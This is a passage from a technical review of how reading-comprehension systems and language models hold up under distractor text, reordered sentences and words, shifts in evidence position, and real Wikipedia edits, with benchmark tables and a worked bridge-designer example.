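| Source and four on the same topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

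For GPT-5 mini, random documents made little difference, while the same number of same-topic documents lowered its score by 3 to 4 points more. That gap is statistically significant when the two sizes are pooled. Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed, and Grok 4.3 showed the expected gap only with four added documents. The researchers ran each condition once and call the effect directional. The prompts with same-topic documents were also 6 to 11% longer at the median, so length may explain part of the gap.

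Text written specifically for the question can have a much larger effect. Bhuiya and colleagues (2024) studied plausible distractors for multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one passage. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) included multi-hop questions in a much broader test of seven models on eleven datasets. They added a random document, an irrelevant chat history or a *hard negative*, which in this study is text a language model wrote to resemble the question.

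Their abstract reports a drop of up to 80%, but this figure is weak evidence about reading. Only three of the eleven datasets test retrieval or reading. The rest test reasoning, tool use or alignment, such as whether answers show social bias. The 80% drop was measured in a single eight-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It was also calculated with a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down almost by itself, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average over the eleven datasets, the relative drop would be about 45%.

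The separate results for MuSiQue and SealQA, two of the retrieval and reading datasets, are more useful here. MuSiQue contains multi-hop questions, and SealQA contains questions meant for systems that search the web.

| Model | MuSiQue: clean | Random document | Hard negative | SealQA: clean | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
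| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 64.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 60.4 | 53.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 52.8 | 41.2 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 21.1 |

On MuSiQue, every model lost more with a hard negative than with a random document, in most cases far more. But a model's resistance to hard negatives depended heavily on the dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% of its score on MuSiQue and only 2% on SealQA, while gpt-oss-120b lost 24% and 38%. The two models therefore rank in opposite order on the two datasets, even though the distractors were made the same way.

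These losses may be much larger than those Luo and colleagues reported because the models and the distractors both differ. A real document on the same topic shares vocabulary with the source but may contain nothing that looks like an answer. Text written to resemble the question is more likely to contain a rival answer, as AddSent's sentences do by design. A controlled comparison would vary only the presence of a rival answer and keep the topic and length constant, which neither study did.

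The medical questions of Hong and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. An older benchmark, MedDistractQA, uses the same two types of irrelevant sentence, which either describe other people or use medical terms jokingly or metaphorically. Its sentences lowered the accuracy of nine open models by 7 to 13 points. For the new test, a language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote up to eight sentences for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that moved that model most strongly towards a wrong answer. These sentences lowered the nine models' accuracy by 19 to 32 points. They are no more closely related to the patient's case than the older ones, but they steer models towards a wrong option more effectively. Two doctoral students in epidemiology independently examined 100 of the questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer.

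Sentences chosen to mislead gpt-oss-120b also misled nine other models, a modern counterpart to the transfer that Jia and Liang found. The distractors worked best where a model was already unsure. In the two models examined for this effect, 57 to 78% of previously correct answers switched to the targeted option when the model had only slightly preferred the correct one, compared with 10 to 25% when the preference had been strong.

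A distractor's similarity to the relevant text does no harm if the question clearly identifies that text. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, varied this similarity in three artificial reasoning tasks while keeping the number of distractors constant. Accuracy fell in word problems when the distractors had the same topic but needed a different calculation, and fell more in analogies when they followed a different rule. It did not fall in the third task, where the model had to follow a chain of statements, because the names in the question showed which chain to follow.

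### More distractors

In their HotpotQA experiment, Kukreja and colleagues varied the number of unnecessary paragraphs. These are the exact-match scores before any repair:

| Unnecessary paragraphs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 72 | 72 | 42 |
| 2 | 70 | 62 | 74 | 42 |
| 4 | 44 | 40 | 50 | 32 |
| 6 | 22 | 30 | 26 | 22 |
| 8 | 18 | 24 | 22 | 18 |

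Adding two paragraphs lowered only Mistral-7B's score, but adding eight cut all four models' scores by more than half. HotpotQA's standard ten-paragraph test also includes eight extra paragraphs. Scores declined less regularly on PubMedQA, which asks biomedical questions about research abstracts. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82% to 54% with two irrelevant abstracts but scored 60% with four.

Distracting text can also lower the scores of larger and newer models. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models on two reading datasets and averaged the results. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, F1 fell from about 46 with one paper to 24 with seven. On CUAD, where the task is to find clauses in legal contracts, it fell from about 74 with one piece of text to 48 with fifty.

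These losses are much larger than the 1.5 points that GPT-5 mini lost when Luo and colleagues added four random documents. The kind of document chosen at random may explain some of the difference. Most scientific papers have a dataset, a method and a main result, so a randomly chosen paper can contain a plausible answer to a question about another. The same is true of contracts. The question may even become ambiguous if the prompt does not identify the paper or contract it is about.

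In all of these experiments, adding distractors also lengthens the text. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of documents from two to four, GPT-5 mini lost 3.0 points with same-topic documents and 1.9 with random ones. Most of the same-topic decline could therefore be due to length, although both drops are too small to conclude much from single runs.

Lee and colleagues studied how distractors affect the amount of reasoning models produce. As distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Making the distractors longer did not lengthen the reasoning. The researchers infer that the models were treating similar text as possible evidence, not just processing more words. As the researchers added hard negatives, up to ten, the models' output also became steadily less certain.

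### The position of the distractor

Jia and Liang call their choice to put the distractor last somewhat arbitrary, and it seems to have made little difference for the BiDAF model. When trained on ordinary SQuAD data, BiDAF scored 34.8 on the standard test. It scored 34.3 on the variant that defeated the retrained model, in which the distractor came first and the fake answers were different. Because the position and the fake answers changed together, one effect may have hidden the other.

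Position matters more in the medical test. Hong and colleagues placed the same sentence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of each patient's case, just before the question. All nine models were least accurate with the distractor at the end, by 4.1 to 10.5 points compared with the other positions. These are the accuracies of three of the models with distractors that use a medical term as a joke or metaphor:

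| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.4 | 47.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9 | 44.7 | 36.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model | 64.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 |

The beginning and the middle never differed by more than about 3.5 points, so the effect is mostly confined to the end. This may be because a sentence next to the question has more influence on the answer. The way the researchers chose their distractors could also explain it. If gpt-oss-120b ranked the candidates with each placed at the end of the case, the selection favoured sentences that work well there. Testing randomly chosen sentences in all three positions would help to separate these explanations.

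A test that puts the distractor only at the end may therefore overstate the average harm from similar text elsewhere. A system can also pass such a test easily by ignoring the last sentence, and Jia and Liang suspected that their retrained model had learned to do this.

### Comparison with word substitution

Substitution and distractors can both expose a system that matches words instead of meanings, but such a system can still pass both tests when they are used separately. If a tester changes the first sentence to "The Harlow crossing was planned by Ada Finch", the rule that counts shared words still returns Ada Finch, because no other sentence shares any words with the question. If the tester leaves that sentence alone and adds the one about the Barlow bridge, the rule is also right. It gives the wrong answer, Leo Marsh, only when the tester makes both changes.

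The four-word matches in the errors of the BiDAF ensemble suggest that real models behaved similarly. Passages that repeated the question's wording protected the model from distractors, and a well-placed synonym would remove that protection. This evidence is only a correlation, and the questions with a match may also have been easier. A direct test would replace the shared words in the passage and compare the effect of the same distractor before and after.

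Distractors also expose failures that word substitution does not. A system that can match "planned" with "designed" and "crossing" with "bridge" will pass any reasonable synonym test. It can still return the distractor's answer, Leo Marsh, if it does not check that the question is about Harlow and not Barlow. Renaming will not reveal this failure either, because it does not add a second bridge to the passage.

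## Reordering sentences and words

Reordering moves the words of a passage without adding or removing any. The results are harder to interpret than those for substitution or distractors, because a system may keep its score either by reading carefully or by ignoring order altogether.

### What reordering does to a passage

A tester can move one piece of text, such as the sentence or document that contains the answer, and leave the rest in order. *Sentence shuffling* puts the sentences of a passage in random order but keeps each one intact. *Word shuffling* scrambles the words within each sentence or across the whole passage.

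Reordering the Harlow passage never affects the question of who designed the bridge. But in three of the six orders, "It was rebuilt by Tom Reyes" comes before the sentence that names the bridge, so a reader has to guess what "It" refers to.

If there is a second bridge, a new order can even change the answer:

> The Harlow bridge was designed by Ada Finch in 1902. The Barlow bridge was designed by Leo Marsh in 1911. It was rebuilt by Tom Reyes after the flood of 1931.

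In this passage, Tom Reyes rebuilt the Barlow bridge. Swapping the first two sentences changes that to the Harlow bridge, although every word is the same. A tester who kept the old reference answer would then mark a careful reader's correct answer wrong.

Shuffling words usually does more damage than shuffling sentences. "By Finch the in designed 1902 bridge Ada was Harlow" is still decipherable, because people design bridges and bridges don't design people. Shuffling "Finch beat Reyes" loses the meaning, because the same three words could also say that Reyes won. When the answer has to be a span of the text, the tester must also keep that span in one piece. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) did this by cutting the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffling the segments. If the answer is "Ada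 Finch", each segment is two words long. Longer answers leave more of the original phrasing intact, so the test is more severe for some questions than for others.

### Shuffled sentences

Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of the test passages without retraining their five BERT models. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Average passage length (words) | Original order | Shuffled sentences | Relative drop |
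|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 120 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 7% |
| TriviaQA | 746 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 96 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 12% |
| QuAC | 395 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 3% |
| NewsQA | 709 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 20% |

Sen and Saffari point out that the two datasets with the largest losses, TriviaQA and NewsQA, have passages of more than 700 words, and suggest that shuffling hurts performance more on long passages. This may be because their models process at most 384 tokens at a time and split longer passages into overlapping pieces, so shuffling can put the answer in one piece and the sentence that explains it in another.

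Passage length does not explain the results on the other three datasets, though. Natural Questions has the shortest passages, but its score falls more than SQuAD's or QuAC's. QuAC, whose questions come from conversations, has passages more than three times as long as SQuAD's, but its score falls least. That score had little room to fall, because it was only 33.3 to begin with and was still 20.2 when the researchers deleted the question.

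The researchers also conclude that the models do not rely on simple cues such as position. That is plausible for SQuAD. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, however, a model that had learned to prefer early sentences would lose accuracy in the same way, and the experiment does not rule out such a preference.

Sugawara and colleagues ran a larger version of the test with BERT-large on ten datasets and shuffled words as well as sentences. They averaged each result over five random shuffles. The table gives F1 for the first four datasets and accuracy for the two multiple-choice ones, RACE and MCTest (short fictional stories). CoQA, like QuAC, consists of questions from conversations.

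| Dataset | Original | Sentences shuffled | Words shuffled within sentences | Words shuffled across the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 62.1 | 35.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 64.4 | 52.4 |
| CoQA | 77.4 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 29.8 |
| HotpotQA | 63.6 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 23.6 |
| RACE | 68.8 | 66.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 |
| MCTest | 87.8 | 82.5 | 70.6 | 47.2 |

Across all ten datasets, the average relative drop was 4.6% for shuffled sentences, 21.5% for words shuffled within sentences and 38.4% for words shuffled across the passage. HotpotQA lost the most from sentence shuffling, 15.6%. Most of its questions need facts from two paragraphs, and its contexts average 48 sentences, so shuffling can move a sentence far from the one that names the person or thing it describes.

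Sugawara and colleagues use these figures to judge the datasets, not the model. If even one model answers a question correctly both before and after a shuffle, the question can be solved without the original order. A model's failure after the shuffle doesn't prove that the question needs the original order, since another model might still solve it. By this reasoning, the 1.3% drop on SQuAD 1.1 means that few of its questions require a reader to follow the order of sentences. The researchers cite an earlier finding by Min and colleagues that more than 90% of these questions can be answered from a single sentence.

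A small average can also hide two opposite changes. SQuAD 2.0 mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, for which the correct response is "no answer". Sugawara and colleagues give separate F1 scores for the two groups:

| Passage | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| Sentences shuffled | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 38.8 | 90.2 |
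| Words shuffled across the passage | 9.1 | 95.5 |

When the researchers scrambled all the words, the model almost stopped answering, so its score fell sharply on one half of the test and rose on the other. The combined score of 52.4 therefore mostly reflects refusals rather than moderate resistance to shuffling. Refusing may be right, because a scrambled passage may no longer support any answer.

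Model size may matter too. On SQuAD 2.0, Sen and Saffari's BERT-base lost 7% from sentence shuffling, while BERT-large lost 1.5% in another study. The two studies also handled unanswerable questions differently, so size may not explain the whole gap.

### Shuffled words

When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words across the whole passage, scores fell by a relative average of 55.6% on span datasets and 21.3% on multiple-choice ones. A multiple-choice system can compare each option with the words in the passage, whatever their order, and can use clues in the options themselves, while a span system has to find the answer in the text. With both the passage and the question removed, the model still scored 34.9% on RACE, where guessing gives 25%.

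In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) reversed the procedure by training BERT on passages with scrambled words and testing it on intact ones. On the high-school part of RACE, it scored 56.6%, compared with 64.7% after ordinary training. But a model trained without passages scored 51.5%, so the scrambled passages added only about five points. On MCScript, which asks about everyday activities, BERT scored 87.7% after ordinary training and 86.5% after training on scrambled passages.

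Part of the drop from word shuffling occurs because the shuffled text is unfamiliar to the model, not because information is lost. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT-large scored 91.5 on the original passages and 62.1 when words were shuffled within sentences in the test passages only. When Sugawara and colleagues also shuffled the training passages, the score rose to 82.4, recovering about two-thirds of the drop. The retrained model may have learned to answer without using word order, and it may also have learned that the answer is always a phrase the shuffle kept whole.

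### People and models on the same shuffles

Whether a model should be able to answer a shuffled passage depends on whether a person could. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, collected human answers as a first step towards training models to be less confident on such inputs. They took 200 SQuAD 1.1 questions for each kind of change and gave each question to three crowdworkers. These are the F1 scores of the people and of two models with ordinary training:

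| Change | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.9 | 87.3 | 53.2 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 26.5 | 29.3 | 10.8 |
| Function words such as "the" and "at" deleted | 54.2 | 61.0 | 28.1 |
| Question deleted | 10.2 | 11.3 | 0.1 |

Shinoda and colleagues infer that the models fail to use features that people need for reading. Both models in the table beat people by more than 30 points on shuffled sentences, which looks like strong evidence for this, but the human score is surprisingly low. If more than 90% of the questions need only one sentence, and shuffling leaves every sentence intact, a patient reader should be able to answer far more than half. Broken references between sentences would explain some of the failures, but probably not so many.

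The instructions probably explain much of the gap. The crowdworkers could leave an answer blank if they found nothing plausible, but the models had to mark a span every time. When the question was deleted, the models still earned 10 to 11 points by guessing, while the crowdworkers earned almost none. A similar gain from guessing could account for more than half of the models' lead of 16 to 19 points on shuffled words.

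The human scores also lack a proper baseline. Shinoda and colleagues took the 91.2 for unmodified passages from the SQuAD leaderboard, so we don't know how their crowdworkers would have done on intact text. The crowdworkers scored 28.1 without function words, which suggests that they gave up easily. Sugawara and colleagues examined 20 SQuAD questions with only the content words left in the passage and judged all 20 to be solvable. Their task was easier, because they only had to find a reasonable basis for the answer and had picked questions that BERT already answered correctly. Shinoda and colleagues also deleted function words from the question. Still, the gap between 100% and 28.1 is too large for the missing words alone to explain.

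The two studies differ almost as much on shuffled words. Sugawara and colleagues judged 70% of their SQuAD questions solvable after the words were shuffled within sentences, about the same as the model's 70.5%. In the other study, people scored 10.8, but the researchers had also scrambled the question. One of their questions reads "at represented NFL team the AFC 50 Which Bowl Super?" The shuffle also kept the correct answer, "Denver Broncos", together but left "Carolina" at one end of the passage and "Panthers" near the other. A model could have picked the right team because it was the only intact name.

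The models' confidence is better evidence, because forced guessing does not inflate it. Shinoda and colleagues measured the *entropy* of each prediction, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one span and 11.9 when it spreads the probability evenly. Sentence shuffling raised BERT's average entropy only from 1.38 to 1.43, so the order of the sentences hardly affected its confidence. Word shuffling raised the average to 3.53, which shows less confidence but is still far from the maximum.

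### When order is redundant

A system can ignore order without performing worse when the passage supplies the same information in another way. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) tested whether this explains why scrambling words often has so little effect. They trained a language model to restore the original order of scrambled sentences. It succeeded in 94.8% of cases with sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing, and in 50.6%, roughly chance, with sentences like "Sam beats John".

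They then gave each sentence *s* and its scrambled version *t* a redundancy score, the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(s; t) = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

Here p(s) is the probability of the sentence by itself, and q(s | t) is the probability the restoring model assigns to it after seeing the scrambled words. If the scrambled words raise the probability of the original from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, the PMI is 9. A higher PMI means that word order adds less information beyond the words themselves.

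Chen and colleagues compared these scores with RoBERTa's behaviour on seven language tasks. RoBERTa was more likely to keep its answer when the word order was redundant, although the estimate is imprecise and its interval just includes zero. Its predictions about the sentiment of film reviews hardly depended on PMI, but its answers on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, changed much more often when the order was hard to recover. At least on BoolQ, the model seems to have used word order where it mattered.

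In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found evidence that BERT-type models often ignore word order. They took only examples that the models had classified correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five of six tasks, 75 to 90% of the predictions stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. On one of these tasks, deciding whether a text contains the answer to a question, 89% stayed correct when the question was shuffled.

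The researchers also swapped two random nouns in each sentence, so that "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the same five tasks, 86 to 98% of the predictions stayed the same. Redundancy is a weaker explanation here, because the new sentence is grammatical and often means something else. Some swaps, as in "cats and dogs", do not change the meaning, and a new meaning does not always require a new label. But models that used word order fully would probably have changed more of their predictions.

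All of these shuffling results come from encoder-only models. The closest evidence for language models that generate text involves gentler reordering or different material. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) reports a loss of 0.6% in accuracy when 5% of the words move by up to five tokens. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of written reasoning before a model drew its answer from them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this did not change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1 at all. A line that states a result is just as useful in a new place, which is also why shuffling sentences has so little effect on SQuAD performance.

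### Where the evidence stands in a long input

Current models often receive many documents at once, and testers usually move a whole document instead of shuffling its sentences. In the classic experiment, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues placed the document with the answer at different points among others that lacked it. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when that document was near the start or end and low when it was in the middle, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026).

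*Mixing Matters* (2026) isolates the effect of position in the same ten-document test. For each question, the researchers write ten prompts with the same nine distractors and move only the document with the answer. They subtract accuracy when that document is in the middle from accuracy when it is at the start and at the end. A prompt without the answer shows how often a model succeeds by guessing or from memory, and a prompt with only the right document shows whether it can answer the question at all. In a check on 200 questions, reordering the distractors shifted average accuracy by no more than 2.3 points.

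A model's memory can hide a position effect, just as it can hide a failure to use the passage. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) describes models falling back on what they know, especially when the relevant passage is in an unfavourable place. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) therefore uses obscure questions that a set of models failed without the Wikipedia page and answered correctly with it. It varies the length of the input as well as the position, because the biases change as the input nears the maximum a model can take.

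The effect of distractors also depends on where the answer passage is. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, tested a small open model (1.9 billion parameters). It did best when the answer passage came right before the question and worst when it stood between distractors. With the answer passage first, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.7% with one distractor after it to 37.8% with four. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports almost no loss between 10 and 30 documents when the answer came first, and says that position had a larger effect. But that comparison involved one model, and the position test had only 40 questions.

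*Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024) found on MuSiQue that when a question needs several documents, their order can matter even if the prompt contains only the supporting documents. Suppose the question is where the designer of the Harlow bridge was born, and one document names Ada Finch as the designer while another gives her birthplace. Most language models process text from left to right, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. If the birthplace comes first, the model processes it before anything has linked Finch to the bridge. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) hypothesizes that this restriction does the least harm when the documents follow the order of the reasoning steps.

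Recent measurements suggest that the effect has weakened in some models but not disappeared. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports that models that reason at length before answering show low position bias in question answering over several documents. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the task, a school mathematics problem, from the end of a long input to the middle. In inputs with 64,000 tokens of other solved problems, this move lowered the accuracy of MiMo-v2-Flash from 96% to 8% and that of its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from 100% to 68%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 stayed within 6 points. Each figure is based on only 50 problems.

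When the surrounding problems had no solutions, however, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points. This drop may be a poor measure of how well models find evidence, because a model given many unanswered problems could take a later one as its task. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the wrong answers from the first five models tested matched the answer to another problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Part of the apparent position effect may therefore come from competing answers, which distractors also introduce.

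Models can also do well in the middle without reading well. On two of the tasks in *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long texts in several languages, accuracy was lowest in the middle. On a third, which required choosing a missing sentence, most models did best there. The researchers attribute that success to surface overlap and simple connecting words, not to a grasp of the sentence's role.

### Reading a small drop

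If a tester renames Ada Finch throughout the passage and the new passage makes sense, a careful reader can still answer from it, so a drop in score counts against the system. Shuffling sentences or words may give a careful reader good reason to stop answering, so a drop after a shuffle does not necessarily show a weakness.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, a shuffle breaks the reference that ten of them depend on, and the tester keeps the original answers. A careful reader answers all 100 correctly on the original passages but leaves those ten blank on the shuffled ones, a relative drop of 10%. A system that ignores order and returns the name nearest to "rebuilt" is marked correct on all 100 both times, so by the usual measure it is more robust than the careful reader.

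A model that can answer from scrambled words can also be misled when scrambled words are added to a passage. Si and colleagues tested BERT models with ordinary training on passages that ended with a scrambled mixture of the question and the wrong options. In one story, the narrator wakes up at 7:00, and the added text reads "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" The added words form no statement, so the correct answer stays the same, but accuracy on the high-school part of RACE fell from 64.7% to 34.5%.

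Scoring questions that need one sentence separately from those that need several would remove some of the ambiguity, as would counting refusals separately. The clearest test uses questions whose answer depends on sentence order, such as "Which bridge did Tom Reyes rebuild?" in the passage with two bridges. The tester asks it twice, swapping the passage's first two sentences in between, and gives credit only if the system answers "Barlow" the first time and "Harlow" the second. A system that ignores order gives the same answer both times.

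## Editing the paragraph, with the answer kept or changed

People revising a paragraph often replace words, add sentences and move others, so one edit can combine all the interventions described so far. An edit can also change the facts in the paragraph, for example so that the town rejects Ada Finch's design and builds Tom Reyes's instead.

### Edits from Wikipedia's history

Most interventions come from a researcher's program or instructions, and the altered text may not resemble anything a system would be given in actual use. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used real edits from Wikipedia, which keeps past versions of its articles. Their procedure has five steps.

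1. They collect the past versions of every article behind a dataset's passages and compare each version with the one before it.
2. They keep paragraphs that an editor modified and ignore those that an editor simply added or deleted. Both versions must have more than 500 characters.
3. They look for the dataset's passages among the older versions. The newer version of a match becomes the edited passage. If a passage has several matches, they pick one at random.
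4. They keep an edited passage only if it still contains all the reference answers to at least one question.
5. They give each system the same questions with the old passage and with the new one.

The check for reference answers only tests whether the answer's words appear in the edited passage. It would accept the version in which the town rejects Ada Finch's design, because "Ada Finch" still appears, even though the correct answer is now Tom Reyes. Such cases seem to be a minority, since people could still answer correctly from 86% of 210 edited passages that had misled at least one model.

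The edits barely affected encoder-only models. Across the 16 that Wu and colleagues tested, F1 fell by a relative 0.2% to 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. As with shuffled sentences, the effect on SQuAD 2.0 depended on whether the question was answerable. Every model lost between 1.4% and 3.06% on answerable questions, while ten of the 16 improved slightly on unanswerable ones. The edits apparently made many models slightly more likely to predict that a passage contains no answer.

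Generative models were about as stable on the same passages. Wu and colleagues tested several open language models and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Performance changed by less than 1.4% in either direction for nearly all the models. The exception was Falcon-7B-Instruct, which lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

### Where the edit falls

A small average drop could mean that models cope well with edits, or that most edits don't change the relevant text. To see what distinguished the failures, Wu and colleagues compared two sets of 384 SQuAD 2.0 questions. In one set, an edit had made at least one encoder-only model fail. In the other, every model stayed correct. They also labelled the edits in both sets by purpose, such as copy editing, adding content, updating facts or vandalism.

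The edits had a similar mix of purposes whether models failed or succeeded, and vandalism sometimes helped a model reach the right answer. The correlation between the size of an edit and failure was also close to zero.

The location of the edit did matter. The editor had left the answer sentence untouched for 34.5% of the answerable questions that went wrong, compared with 71.5% of those that stayed right. The odds of failure were therefore almost five times as high when the edit changed that sentence. But over a third of the failures happened with the answer sentence intact, so changes elsewhere in the passage also have some effect.

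In one example, an editor moved the last sentence of a passage about construction projects to the front, shortened it and reworded two of the other four sentences. The sentence containing the answer, "preventable financial problems", kept its wording, and every encoder-only model still answered correctly.

The other passage lists business leaders who studied at the University of Chicago, in one long sentence. The old version mentions Jon Corzine as CEO of Goldman Sachs. An editor added nine names, including Jon Winkelreid, the CEO of TPG Group and a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had attended the university, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B switched from Corzine to Winkelreid. Although the editor only wanted a fuller list, the new name works like one of Jia and Liang's distractors, because "CEO" and "Goldman Sachs" both apply to Winkelreid even though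 he was never described as CEO of Goldman Sachs.

### Harder questions and harder datasets

Wu and colleagues also built two challenge sets from questions on which edits had made encoder-only models fail, then tested generative models that had not been used to select the questions. They counted a language model's response as correct if it contained a reference answer. On the 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.16% to 85.9%, a net loss of 17 questions, and Gemma-7B's fell from 82.1% to 68.4%. On the set from SQuAD 2.0, the language models' scores fell by 4.4% to 28.3% in relative terms.

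In these results, edits that mislead encoder-only models often mislead generative ones too. The challenge sets leave out the many questions that no edit affected, so they don't show how often an ordinary edit causes a failure.

The researchers found larger losses on other datasets without selecting for failures. They applied the Wikipedia procedure to seven more datasets and tested 13 open language models, all from 2024 or earlier. Three of the datasets contain questions that people wrote to defeat BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa.

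| Dataset | Average relative change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −3.89% | +1.2% to −6.6% |
| HotpotQA | −4.71% | −2.6% to −5.9% |
| TyDi QA, English part | −8.62% | −1.7% to −14.5% |
| Questions written to defeat BiDAF | −11.02% | −5.8% to −14.5% |
| Questions written to defeat RoBERTa | −11.06% | −8.5% to −14.3% |
| Questions written to defeat BERT | −12.67% | −5.9% to −16.5% |
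| DROP | −22.24% | −7.8% to −43.2% |

Accuracy may drop more on harder questions because models are less confident in their answers. Hong and colleagues found that medical distractors changed a model's answer far more often when it had scored the correct option only slightly above the others. The drop on BoolQ may be small simply because its questions have yes/no answers, so even a model that can no longer use the passage will be right about half the time.

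Wu and colleagues conclude from the DROP result that edits significantly impair reasoning with numbers. Some of the loss may instead come from outdated reference answers. Suppose a system has to calculate the number of years between the design of the Harlow bridge and the flood. The answer is 29, but it becomes 27 if an editor corrects the design year from 1902 to 1904. The check for reference answers would normally remove this question because "29" is not in the passage. But if the passage also mentioned the bridge's 29 lamps, the question would stay in the test, and a model that correctly answered 27 would be marked wrong.

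### Paraphrasing the passage

Wikipedia editors usually leave much of a paragraph unchanged. Paraphrasing the whole paragraph should be a stronger test of whether a system relies on words that the question and passage share, but it is difficult to change the wording throughout and keep the content the same.

*AdvRACE*, a robustness benchmark based on RACE, was meant to include paraphrased passages. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020), the researchers had a neural network rewrite each sentence to fit a grammatical outline taken from the original. Other outlines gave more varied text but fewer usable questions. Human judges still found 15 of 50 sampled questions unanswerable, 13 because the new passage had lost key information and two because it was unintelligible. The researchers therefore left paraphrases out of the benchmark.

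With that many broken questions, the scores would have meant little. Suppose 30% of the questions in a four-option test have become unanswerable. A perfect reader who guesses on those would score 77.5% on average, so a drop of 22.5 points would not by itself show any weakness in a system.

Language models can write more fluent paraphrases, but including the question in the prompt can make the passage easier to use. The prompts in *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering* (2023) include the question, with an instruction to paraphrase the document in order to answer it. The model can then make the answer more prominent and drop everything else. A robustness test should therefore leave the question out of the paraphrasing prompt.

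Questions are shorter than paragraphs and easier to paraphrase. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with seven billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on reworded questions from ARC, a set of school science questions without passages. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording the questions in six benchmarks changed the models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking.

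A buyer who only needs to pick the best model could therefore often ignore the wording of the questions, but perhaps not that of the passages. Rewriting a passage changes much more text than rewriting a question, and it can also change the words available for the answer if the system answers by marking a span of the passage.

### Edits that reverse a statement

Schlegel and colleagues, who change the answer by inserting a few words such as "almost", call their edits *semantics-altering modifications*. Here is a new passage about Harlow:

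> Ada Finch designed a bridge for Harlow in 1902. Tom Reyes designed a bridge for Harlow in 1911.

If a paragraph says that Ada Finch designed a bridge for Harlow in 1902, she may be the answer to the question "Who designed the first bridge for Harlow?" If the paragraph is edited to say that she *almost* designed one, the answer becomes Tom Reyes. Schlegel and colleagues use six categories of expression to change answers in this way.

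| Category | The first sentence after the change |
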